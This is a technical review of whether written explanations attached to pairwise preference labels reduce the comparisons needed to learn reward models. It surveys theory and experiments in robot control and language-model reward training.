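All three sets of weights predict that the large red box wins 88% of the time. A million labels would determine this figure very precisely and still leave the learner unable to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. The explanation "because it is large" points to the first row, provided the learner can take it to mean that colour doesn't matter. (The method that Hwang and colleagues propose uses the stated reason as a direction along which the learner must account for the preference.)

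A different comparison could also resolve the ambiguity. If either size or redness has all the weight, the majority of three labels on a large blue box and a small red one correctly identifies which it is 96% of the time. The explanation therefore replaces only about three labels for a learner that can choose a new pair, though no number of labels on the original pairs would resolve the ambiguity.

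In chatbot data, features often coincide, but not always. For example, suppose the more accurate response is usually also the longer one, and the learner is estimating the weight of accuracy. Unless an explanation has ruled out length, it must estimate the weight of length too. The table shows how many times more labels this takes than estimating the weight of accuracy alone. The figures follow from the Fisher information for close pairs whose responses always differ by the same amount in each feature.

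| Pairs in which the more accurate response is also longer | Labels needed, relative to a learner that knows length is irrelevant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 time |
| 75% | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 5 times |
| 99% | 25 times |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Ruling out a feature thus saves a great deal when the overlap is nearly complete and almost nothing when the data are varied.

### Splitting a close pair into its parts

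Two responses can differ greatly and still have similar rewards. Suppose the first is clearer, which adds 2.0 to the reward gap, but less accurate, which subtracts 1.8, so the total gap is 0.2. If people's judgments of clarity and accuracy follow the Bradley–Terry model with these contributions as gaps, they will find it much harder to judge which response is better overall than which is clearer or which is more accurate.

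| Question | Share of answers that are right | Answers for a majority that is right about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | 55% | about 270 |
| Which response is clearer? | 88% | 3 |
| Which response is more accurate? | 86% | 3 |

Six answers about the features are enough to establish that the pair is a trade-off, which 270 overall labels would not reveal. Explanations can provide the same information even when the label goes the wrong way. In this pair, the worse response wins 45% of the time. A labeller who picks it will probably mention its accuracy, which is a real advantage and a feature that matters to them. The label misleads the learner slightly about the winner, but the explanation is still correct. (This wouldn't help with two near-duplicates, which have no large difference to mention.)

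The feature judgments don't show which response is better overall, because that depends on how much the labeller values clarity relative to accuracy. If clarity mattered half as much to the labeller, it would add 1.0 instead of 2.0, and the gap would be −0.8. The second response would then be better overall, even though the first would still be clearer and the second still more accurate.

Estimating the two contributions separately and subtracting one from the other would take the learner about 2,400 answers to find the winner with 95% confidence, compared with about 270 ordinary labels, even if the judgments followed the table exactly. The learner can infer little about the size of a gap from reliable answers, and the errors of the two estimates add up.

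The table also assumes that people judge a feature more reliably when it matters more to them, but a reader may spot the clearer text every time and still care little about clarity. Consistent judgments then show how easy the difference is to see, and collecting more of them won't reveal the exchange rate.

Overall labels on close pairs reveal the exchange rate between features. If the clearer but less accurate response wins 55 times out of 100, the labeller values its extra clarity about as much as the accuracy it lacks. An explanation makes these labels more useful by showing which features the labeller is trading off, but it doesn't replace them. An explanation could also state the exchange rate directly, as in "I'd accept clumsy prose to avoid any factual error", but one that only names a feature doesn't give the rate.

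### Explanations that correct a mistake

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes precisely how a learner can use named features. In the paper's example, a learner that sorts animals into classes is shown a seahorse. It predicts "mammal" and gives a horse as a similar animal it has seen before. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and names a feature that distinguishes it from a horse, such as living in water.

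The learner turns these replies into a list of rules:

1. Each rule consists of an example, its class and a list of conditions. A new animal that meets all the conditions gets that class.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the learner adds a condition to the rule. For instance, if a rule for mammals wrongly covers the seahorse, the learner adds "doesn't live in water".
3. If no rule applies, the learner predicts a default class. If that is wrong, it adds a new rule with the feature the teacher named as its first condition.

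Every mistake adds one condition. Suppose the animals fall into m groups, each with a single class, and one feature is always enough to separate two groups with different classes. Each group then gets at most one rule with at most m conditions, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes. With 10 groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, however many features exist. If the teacher uses only 3 different features, the limit falls to 30. In an illustration with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before learning the classes.

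This can apply to preferences if each pair of responses is an item and "the first wins" or "the second wins" is its class. But a single feature has to separate the groups every time. In a trade-off, a clarity advantage worth 2.0 beats an accuracy advantage worth 1.8 but loses to one worth 2.5. The learner would need many narrow groups to represent this, which would make m² large. Dasgupta and colleagues allow features that combine other features, so the teacher could use "the weighted sum favours the first response" as a single feature, but stating that feature would require stating the reward function.

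Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, show how large the advantage of explanations over labels alone can be. In their example, every item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and one unknown feature determines the label. The learner starts by predicting "no" for everything and gives an item with no features as its example. At the learner's first mistake, the teacher has to name a feature that the new item has and the example lacks. The teacher names the one that determines the label, and the learner never makes another mistake. Without explanations, infinitely many features remain possible after any number of labels, and an adversary who chooses the items can force a mistake in every round.

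Here the explanation states the whole rule, and neither the labels nor the explanations contain errors. Labels on close pairs contain many.

In the model of *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), the teacher can behave arbitrarily in some rounds, called exceptions. With m groups and e exceptions, the limit in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) is

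$$m(m-1) + m\,e$$

For 1,000 comparisons with a gap of 0.2, about 450 labels favour the worse response. With 10 groups, the formula then gives an upper limit of 4,590 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing. The same paper has a better result for items that arrive at random, where the share of mistakes can approach the share of exceptions.

Errors can do more harm with explanations than with labels alone. Bar Oz and colleagues compare problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes when there are no errors. With labels only, e wrong labels raise that limit to e plus a term of order √(ed) + d. With explanations, the limit can be as high as about (e + 1)d. If d is 10 and there are 20 errors, the limit is roughly 44 mistakes with labels only, ignoring constants, and between 188 and 230 with explanations.

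The higher figure comes from an artificial problem in which explanations reveal nothing until the learner has collected d of them for the same example. A single false example can therefore waste d rounds before the learner notices. Other problems are less sensitive to such errors, and explanations often make d much smaller. But the result rules out a general guarantee that a few wrong explanations do little harm.

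### Learning from any kind of language feedback

Feature feedback restricts the teacher to naming one feature at a time. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) allow the feedback to be any text. In their model, the learner takes an action, such as proposing a solution, and receives a comment on it but never sees the action's reward.

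The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible description of the problem that implies a reward for every action. A verifier, which could be a language model, checks whether each hypothesis is compatible with a comment. For example, the hypothesis "this person cares only about accuracy" is incompatible with the comment "I chose the less accurate answer because it was clearer". The learner discards incompatible hypotheses and acts on those that remain.

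Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action's reward is still uncertain given the comments on the earlier ones. The reward is uncertain if two hypotheses both nearly fit all those comments but predict clearly different rewards for the new action. The more a comment reveals about the reward, the shorter this sequence is.

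Their main example is a solution with L steps and several options for each step, only one of which is right. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of the dimension, with figures for 5 steps and 10 options per step.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × L | 50 |
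| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole right solution | 1 | 1 |

Pointing out the first wrong step lets the learner find one step at a time, which makes the problem exponentially easier than learning from an all-or-nothing reward. But such a reward reveals almost nothing about a partly correct solution, and pairwise comparisons could reveal much more. Suppose a labeller always prefers the solution that goes wrong later. The learner can then find the right first step by comparing options in a knockout tournament, which takes 9 comparisons. Doing the same for the other steps brings the total to 45 comparisons, about as many as the 50 in the table. The exponential advantage over rewards is therefore not evidence of an exponential advantage over comparisons.

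Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder, by this measure, than learning from numerical rewards, as long as the comments let the verifier tell apart any hypotheses that imply different rewards. They list pairwise comparisons as an exception to this condition. Adding a reason to the label may not change that, since a reason like "The first is clearer" doesn't reveal the reward of either response.

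Their general guarantee does not need this condition. It says that regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{\text{transfer eluder dimension}}$$

leaving out terms for the number of hypotheses and logarithms. Halving the average regret per round then takes 16 times as many rounds, although the figure improves to 4 if the verifier's score has a suitable form. The guarantee also has three requirements:

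- The true description of the problem is among the hypotheses, and the learner can work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies.
- The verifier can interpret the comments.
- On average, the true hypothesis fits the comments on every action at least as well as any other.

The last requirement allows for random errors but not systematic ones. If labellers prefer longer responses but regularly say they chose them for accuracy, a false hypothesis may fit the comments best.

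There is no matching lower bound. A comment that names the best action makes the problem trivial, but the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite because the rewards of the other actions remain unknown. A large dimension therefore doesn't prove that a problem is hard, and comparing two dimensions doesn't prove how many rounds an explanation saves.

### A theorem about explained preferences

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, address pairwise comparisons with written explanations directly. Their theorem concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a learner's average loss on its training pairs and on new pairs. For a learner with explanations and one without, the gap is at most

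$$\text{with: }\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta\big)} \qquad \text{without: }\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S\mid Z)\big)}$$

Here n is the number of training pairs, σ describes how much the loss varies, Z is the labels, S is the prompts and responses, and θ is the trained model. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The term I(θ; S | Z) is large when the model encodes many details of the training texts, for example when it memorises them.

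The theorem replaces I(θ; S | Z) with two small numbers, η and δ. η limits how much information an explanation can contain beyond the label, and δ limits how much the model learns from the texts beyond the labels and explanations. If η + δ is smaller than I(θ; S | Z) and the other terms are similar, the learner with explanations has the smaller bound. Just and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce the number of labels needed.

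This doesn't follow from the bounds alone. Both are upper limits, so the learner with the lower limit may still have the larger generalisation gap. A small gap also doesn't imply accurate predictions, since a learner that ignores its data and guesses on every pair has no gap.

A more basic problem is that the learner with explanations also sees an explanation when it predicts the label of a new pair. If the explanation begins "The first response is better because", the learner can get the label from the explanation alone. This makes it easy to keep δ small, but a reward model has to judge new responses without explanations. In their experiments, Just and colleagues train a language model to write explanations and don't supply any for new prompts, so the theorem doesn't describe the method they tested.

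The condition on η excludes much of what makes explanations useful. "The first response is better" adds nothing to the label, so it satisfies the condition with η equal to 0. An explanation that names one of 100 equally likely features adds 6.6 bits of information. Explanations that name the same feature every time can also satisfy the condition, but the learner gains nothing more from them after the first few.

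This condition is stricter than it looks. Just and colleagues state it for a single explanation, but their proof depends on the information in all n explanations together, which is n times as much if the pairs are independent. That factor of n cancels the n in the denominator, so this part of the bound no longer shrinks as the data grow. For a loss between 0 and 1, explanations that name one of three equally likely features give a bound of at least 0.74, however many pairs there are. With 100 equally likely features, the bound is at least 1.5, which is more than the largest possible gap.

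The condition on δ also lacks a full proof. Just and colleagues argue that a model can predict the label well from an informative explanation, so it doesn't need to learn much from the texts. They call this justification partial, because whether a model ignores the texts depends on the training method.

The same paper also measures how much an explanation adds to what the texts already reveal about the label. It treats the explanation as a single bit that shows which response it supports. If this bit is always right, it adds 0.99 bits at a gap of 0.2 and 0.13 bits at a gap of 4. On close pairs, the added information is the outcome of a near coin toss, which the training data already contain as the label, so the larger figure doesn't show that explanations are most valuable there. The single bit leaves out the reason itself, the part that could help with other pairs.

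### From named features to free text

If explanations reliably identify the k relevant features out of d, the earlier rate for sparse rewards implies that they reduce the number of labeled comparisons needed by a factor of order log(d/k), even compared with the best possible learner that has only labels. This reduction applies to noisy Bradley–Terry labels, and the learner doesn't need explanations for new pairs.

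But this argument assumes that the list of features is known and that the explanations identify all the relevant ones. With free text, the learner has to work out what "clearer" refers to, which could be shorter sentences, better structure or fewer technical terms. It also has to decide whether an unmentioned feature is irrelevant or just didn't come up. None of these works proves how many noisy comparisons a free-form explanation replaces when the learner has to make these inferences. The results on wrong and missing features suggest that this number depends heavily on how often the inferences are correct.

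## Do explanations reduce the comparisons needed in robot and control tasks?

In some simulated robot tasks, explanations have cut the number of comparisons needed by half, and in one case by more than a factor of ten. Most experiments with people gave every method the same number of comparisons, so they show that explanations can lead to a better reward, but not how many comparisons an explanation replaces.

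In these tasks, people compare trajectories instead of texts. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, which the labeller usually watches as a short clip. Researchers often start with a short list of known features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, which makes it much easier to work out what an explanation refers to.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people choose between two ways of driving a simulated car and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. The learner assumed that a person names feature f with probability

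$$P(f)=\frac{e^{\beta w_f |x_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i |x_i|}}$$

Here w_f is the feature's weight, x_f is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, and β describes how reliably people identify the most important feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with features in place of responses. If distance to other cars contributes 2 to the reward gap, speed contributes 1 and nothing else differs, a person with β = 1 names distance 49% of the time, speed 18% and each of the other five features 7%. How often people name each feature therefore provides some evidence about the weights, which a list of relevant features alone would not provide.

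In simulations with up to 40 questions, the learner estimated the true weights more accurately and in fewer questions when it also asked about features. In both conditions, it chose which pairs to compare. The advantage held when the simulated users made mistakes, but the error rates for comparisons differed between the conditions, so the feature answers may not explain all of the advantage.

Basu and colleagues based these error rates on a pilot study, in which people compared trajectories much more consistently when they also had to name a feature. According to the fitted values, they would pick the better of two trajectories with a gap of 0.5 about 94% of the time if they also named a feature, compared with 69% if they didn't. Thinking about features may have helped, but the learner also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to judge.

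In the main study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 two-part questions that also asked about features. They then watched cars drive according to the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and preferred the car trained with feature answers 74% of the time. However, the two-part questions provided up to 40 answers, while the plain comparisons provided 20. The study doesn't show whether 40 plain comparisons would have worked as well.

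Participants could also answer "I don't know" when asked for a feature. In a simulation with one reward function, this option raised the probability the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to about 0.8. But when the learner took the option into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their rule for selecting questions, caused the drop.

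### Creating new pairs from an explanation

If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because it is large", we might infer that colour didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn this inference into training data by swapping the values of the unmentioned features and keeping the label. Here, that adds a comparison missing from the original data, in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one.

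They do this for every combination of unmentioned features. With six features, an explanation that names one creates up to 31 new pairs, and one that names three creates up to 7. In the new pairs, the winner has the higher value of an unmentioned feature about as often as the lower value, so the pairs give the learner little evidence that the feature matters. But all the pairs copy a single label, so if that label is wrong, up to 32 training pairs are wrong.

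The inference also fails if people leave out features that matter. Suppose one mushroom beats another by 1 point on colour and by 0.8 points each on shape and smell, but the person mentions only colour. Swapping the shape and smell values between the two mushrooms leaves the original winner 0.6 points worse, but the new label still marks it as the winner.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. A simulated oracle picked the better mushroom, picked the better one on each separate feature, and named the features that mattered. With all this information, the learner needed fewer pairs to learn an accurate reward than it did with plain comparisons. Both the feature-by-feature answers and the swapping helped. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, because swapping creates the most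 new pairs in that case.

The method also learned from fewer comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features. In this task, people wrote the descriptions, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

Finally, 36 people in three groups answered 30 questions each about the mushrooms, with similar results. But Peng and colleagues had given them the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they weren't expressing their own tastes. Someone who has just applied a written rule is probably more accurate about which features mattered than someone who just likes one mushroom better.

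### Pointing to the moment that mattered

An explanation can also show which part of a trajectory decided the comparison. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) used a simulated oracle that compared clips of walking robots and marked the important time steps. The method trains the reward model to be most sensitive to the marked steps. The marks came from a controller that had already learned the task, and the method doesn't use language.

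Karalus's method, which uses explanations, and the baseline, PEBBLE, each learned from 700 comparisons. Karalus's method had a higher average reward during training in all three environments, but the difference was clear only in Hopper, a one-legged robot. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. Both methods eventually reached the same reward. The explanations sped up training in one environment, but Karalus didn't test whether the method could do as well with fewer comparisons.

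*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses written reasons instead. Suppose a person prefers a clip because the robot kept its distance from people. GPT-4 identifies that the feature is distance from people, that its value was high, and that the person liked this behaviour. The method then finds the part of the clip where the distance was greatest and trains the reward model to score that part highly.

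In simulations of a running robot and a reaching arm, the learner improved faster with 200 explained comparisons than with 400 plain ones, even though the oracle got 10% of the comparisons wrong. However, the simulated explanations were unusually helpful because they referred to forward speed for the runner and distance to the target for the arm, which largely determine the true reward in these tasks. The comparisons were still necessary. On the running task, the final reward was 2,378 with both comparisons and explanations, but only 635 with 200 explanations alone and 968 with 400.

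Holk and colleagues also recruited 43 people to judge a robot moving through a space with three pedestrians, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group of 20 gave 400 plain comparisons in total, and the other gave 400 with optional written reasons. The robot reached a reward of just above 0.8 with the reasons and about 0.6 without them. The reasons seem to have helped even though people wrote them for only 61% of their preferences.

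In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to turn instructions and explanations into an estimate of the feature weights, which they combine with evidence from comparisons. They report faster learning in tasks that include planning car routes. But the estimate also draws on instructions the person gives before the first comparison, so the improvement doesn't come only from explaining choices.

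### Making the reason account for the preference

Naming a feature doesn't prevent a learner from also relying on others. Hwang and colleagues address this with a method called ReCouPLe, designed for cases like the red and blue boxes, where two features always coincide. It works as follows:

1. A fixed language model turns the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube", into a vector θ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another vector ψ.
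2. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. The reward is the product φ·θ.
3. The method projects φ onto the reason. This splits it into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

4. The reward splits in the same way, into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training makes the first part predict the label through the Bradley–Terry formula.
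5. In the strict version, training also pushes the second part to be equal for both trajectories. A looser version only encourages the first part to account for more of the preference than the second.

For example, let the reason be (1, 0), the task (0.8, 0.6), the winning trajectory (3, 1) and the losing one (1, 0). The rewards are 3.0 and 0.8. Of the gap of 2.2, the reason accounts for 1.6 and the remainder for 0.6. The strict version widens the first part of the gap and shrinks the second towards zero. If the remainder represents colour, the reward model can then no longer use colour to explain the preference. (An extra term in the loss keeps the part along the reason from taking over the whole reward.)

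Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Each model trained on two tasks together. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. They then swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right trajectory after the swap. The columns with reasons are for the strict version.

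| Training pairs per task | Picking, no reasons | Picking, with reasons | Placing, no reasons | Placing, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% | 77% | 92% |

On the picking task, 200 pairs with reasons worked better than 2,000 without. On the placing task, 500 pairs with reasons beat every result without them. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which may be why accuracy on the placing task without reasons fell when the number of pairs rose from 1,000 to 2,000.

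These savings apply to data in which colour predicts the answer. On test pairs with the original colours, 1,000 plain comparisons per task were already enough for at least 95% accuracy, so reasons could add little. The experiment didn't test whether a few training pairs with swapped colours would have worked as well as the reasons.

Reasons helped mainly because ReCouPLe ruled out the features they didn't mention. When Hwang and colleagues removed the constraint on the remainder, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%, about the same as with plain comparisons. A simpler method that used the reason as an additional score also did little better than plain comparisons.

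The benefit varied between tasks and inputs. For models trained on four tasks together, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77%, but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%. The improvement was much larger when the models took images as input. After training on two tasks, the model without reasons got 17% of the picking pairs right, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on colour. The model with reasons got 71% right.

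Another experiment tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. The models trained on 6,000 comparisons from three tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it past a wall. They then judged trajectories for lifting a puck with no wall in the way. Without reasons, they got 54.7% of the pairs right, barely better than guessing. The strict version of ReCouPLe got 66.3% and the looser one 62.7%. The test contained only 100 pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

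A program, not a person, supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached "the cube is larger" to every pair, so the reasons were always true and relevant. In the transfer experiment, it picked a component of the true reward as the reason, favouring components on which the winner had a larger advantage, much as in Basu and colleagues' model of people. It could also pick a component on which the winner was no better than the loser.

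Repeating a single reason also helps to explain why ReCouPLe needed reasons on so few pairs. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78% for picking and 94% for placing, almost as high as with reasons on every pair. Using 16 paraphrases of the reason per task slightly improved the results. Human labellers would give different reasons for different pairs, so reasons on only a quarter of the pairs might leave out features that matter.

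### When the robot explains its question

An explanation can also go from the learner to the labeller. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the feature it is unsure about before asking a person to demonstrate the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) apply the same idea to pairwise comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot first learns from demonstrations that neglect some features. For example, a person might show it how to keep a mug of coffee away from a laptop while paying little attention to how close it gets to people.

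The robot then uses its diagnosis of what the demonstrations missed in two ways:

- It starts the comparisons with an informed prior, an initial estimate of the weights. The prior keeps what the demonstrations taught about the well-covered features, discards what they suggested about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then leads to pairs that differ in the neglected features.
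- It tells the labeller which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on that feature. It then interprets the answer as depending on that feature alone.

In simulations, the informed prior improved the average reward by 13% after five comparisons and 11% after ten, compared with ordinary active learning. The largest improvement was 31%, after four comparisons in one of the 20 set-ups. Adding explanations did not help much. They made little difference when two features were neglected, and when only one was, the reward rose early and then declined. When Merker and colleagues added explanations to ordinary active learning, performance levelled off lower than it did without them.

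The decline occurs because the labeller considers only the distance to the laptop. The answers then provide information about that neglected feature, but not about how much it matters compared with others, such as keeping the mug upright.

The results were more favourable with people than in the simulations. Twelve participants tried all four combinations of prior and explanation. For each combination, they made ten comparisons in each of two tasks. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by a similar amount on their own, and using both worked best. The results probably differed because simulated people can weigh every feature in every comparison, while real people may struggle to keep track of four goals at once.

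Merker and colleagues told participants what the four goals were and gave the learner the correct diagnosis of which feature was missing. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the robot directs people's attention to the wrong feature.

Participants found the explained questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But they didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their final rankings showed no clear preference for explanations. One participant liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features without guidance. A third didn't know how much priority to give the named feature, the same problem that limited learning in the simulations.

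### Justifications for safe driving

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues used labellers' reasons to make a simulated racing car safer. The labeller watches two clips and says whether each is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the labeller picks the better one or calls them equal.

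The labeller's reason determines how strongly the reward model has to favour the winner. If the loser was unsafe, the model is trained towards a 100% probability that the winner is preferred, which pushes it to keep widening the reward gap. If the labeller preferred the winner for another reason, the target is 75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry model. The reason therefore works like a strength rating, and gives the learner no information about which feature made the clip unsafe.

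After 500 comparisons, the car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained without them. It slowed down for turns, and its score for covering the track was significantly lower than that of a car trained on plain comparisons with ties. The justifications changed the trade-off between speed and safety, so the result doesn't show that the same preference was learned from fewer labels.

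How cautious the car becomes also depends on the targets the researchers choose. Setting both targets to 100% makes the method equivalent to plain comparisons with ties. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, giving one hazard a higher priority often made the car hit another more frequently.

One person labelled the data for the main results. When a second person labelled the same pairs, the two agreed on 287 of the 293 safety-related pairs that both had answered, and the car trained on the second person's labels also stayed off the grass. But when Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted more than 15% of the safety-related answers, the car no longer drove safely. The method tolerated errors in 60% of the other answers much better than plain comparisons did.

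### Fewer comparisons or a better result

To measure how many comparisons explanations save, an experiment has to vary the number of comparisons. If it uses the same number with and without explanations, it can show only that explanations improve the result.

| Experiment | Source of the explanations | Comparisons with and without explanations | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, simulation | Simulated users | 0 to 40 in both | Fewer comparisons needed |
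| Basu and colleagues, user study | 10 people | 20 and 20 | Final reward |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated oracle and people | Varied in both | Fewer comparisons needed |
| Karalus | Simulated oracle | 700 and 700 | Training speed, clearly in one of three tasks |
| Holk and colleagues, simulation | Simulated oracle | 200 and 400 | Fewer comparisons needed |
| Holk and colleagues, user study | 20 people | 400 and 400 | Final reward |
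| Hwang and colleagues, swapped colours | A program | 200 to 2,000 per task in both | Fewer comparisons needed |
| Merker and colleagues, user study | The robot | 10 and 10 per task | Final reward |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Mainly one person | 500 and 500 | Safety, at the cost of a lower score |

Only Peng and colleagues showed that people's explanations reduced the number of comparisons needed, and in both of their tasks people worked from reward functions the researchers gave them. An explained comparison also counts as one comparison in all of these figures, even when the labeller has to answer a second question or write a sentence. If each explanation took as much effort as another comparison, the 200 explained comparisons in Holk and colleagues' simulation would take as much work as the 400 plain ones.

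## Do explanations reduce the comparisons needed for language models?

In a 2024 experiment, adding LLM-written explanations to DPO cut the number of pairs needed to about a third. Researchers have since trained reward models on human-written explanations, which made the models more accurate, but these experiments don't show how many comparisons a human explanation replaces.

### Training a model to explain the labels

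Just and colleagues, whose theorem doesn't establish a saving, also tested explanations in practice. They showed a language model a prompt, two responses and the label, and asked it why the winner was better. They then trained a language model with DPO and an extra term for the explanation:

$$\text{loss} = \text{DPO loss} - \gamma \log \pi(\text{explanation} \mid \text{prompt, responses, label})$$

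Here π is the model in training, and γ is the weight on the explanations. The formula treats the label and its explanation as one observation. Their joint probability is the probability of the label times that of the explanation given the label, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The model therefore learns to favour the winner and to explain why it won.

The main experiments trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The model wrote its own explanations. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers to 512 test prompts with those of a version given only supervised fine-tuning. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% after 9,000 pairs. With explanations, the model reached 60% after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

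The threefold saving is a rough figure. With 512 test prompts, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, which can correspond to thousands of pairs on a nearly flat learning curve. On the other dataset, UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO got worse as the number of pairs grew, so a similar ratio would mean little. Direct comparisons favoured explanations on both datasets. Even a model trained on only 1,000 explained pairs gave better answers on average than one trained on 11,000 or 12,000 plain pairs.

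The explanations had to match the pairs. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each pair came with another pair's explanation, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model with the original explanations. When they instead reversed the meaning of the explanations, the model won 10%.

Shuffling the explanations leaves the amount and style of the text unchanged, so extra training text alone isn't enough to explain the result. But both tests compare bad explanations with good ones, and a model that learns to write irrelevant text may end up worse than one that never saw an explanation. The tests therefore show that bad explanations do harm more clearly than they show why good ones help.

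General explanations, which named features such as clarity or directness, improved the model faster than detailed ones about the particular texts. Just and colleagues suggest that features shared by many pairs are easier to transfer. This fits the theory that an explanation helps by identifying features that matter in other pairs. The model's own explanations also worked slightly better than those of two other small models, so it didn't need a stronger teacher.

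Differences in answer length make these results harder to interpret. Models trained with ordinary DPO gave answers more than five times as long as models trained with explanations on Orca, and about 1.6 times as long on UltraFeedback. Just and colleagues observed that explanations mentioning conciseness shorten the answers considerably. The preferred answers in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones, so conciseness may be a real preference that DPO failed to learn from the labels. But a developer might get part of the improvement by telling the model to be brief.

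A model can also generate reasons before it is given the label. In *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025), a language model judges each pair several times, with an explanation each time. Every judgment that picks the labelled winner then counts as better than every judgment that doesn't, so two right and three wrong judgments turn one label into six training pairs. Training gives the most weight to pairs in which both the right and the wrong judgment are confident.

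Zhao and colleagues report that training on 3,000 labelled pairs gave results on par with reward models trained on much larger datasets. But they chose these pairs for their quality from a set of about 80,000, so better data may partly explain why they needed fewer pairs. Any error in the original label also carries over to all six training pairs in the example.

### Reasons from human labellers

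A language model that explains someone else's choice can only guess at that person's reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected reasons directly by asking three to five people to judge each pair and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. The dataset contains 40,476 pairs, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged code had worked as software engineers, and those who judged science questions had relevant degrees. They could search the internet but not use language models.

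The labellers rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option of zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points. They then averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.

These rules remove many close pairs from training. Two people who prefer different responses give ratings at least 2 points apart, so the rules keep their disagreement only if the ratings are −1 and 1. A mix of three such ratings averages 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero. The dataset includes these pairs as ties, but the reward models didn't train on them, so they trained only on pairs where all three remaining labellers preferred the same response.

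Labellers' reasons may be fairly general, and a reason like "it is more helpful" adds almost nothing to the label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons labellers wrote for an earlier dataset in the series. Factors related to helpfulness came up in 90.1% of the reasons, style in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views and similar factors in 1.4%. The guidelines had told labellers to focus on substance, which may have affected both their choices and their reasons. The classification also doesn't show whether the stated reasons were the true ones.

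### Right for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning they write a critique of both responses before naming the better one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the labelled winner. With only two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model understands 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses. Training then reinforces the critiques that led to those guesses as if they were sound.

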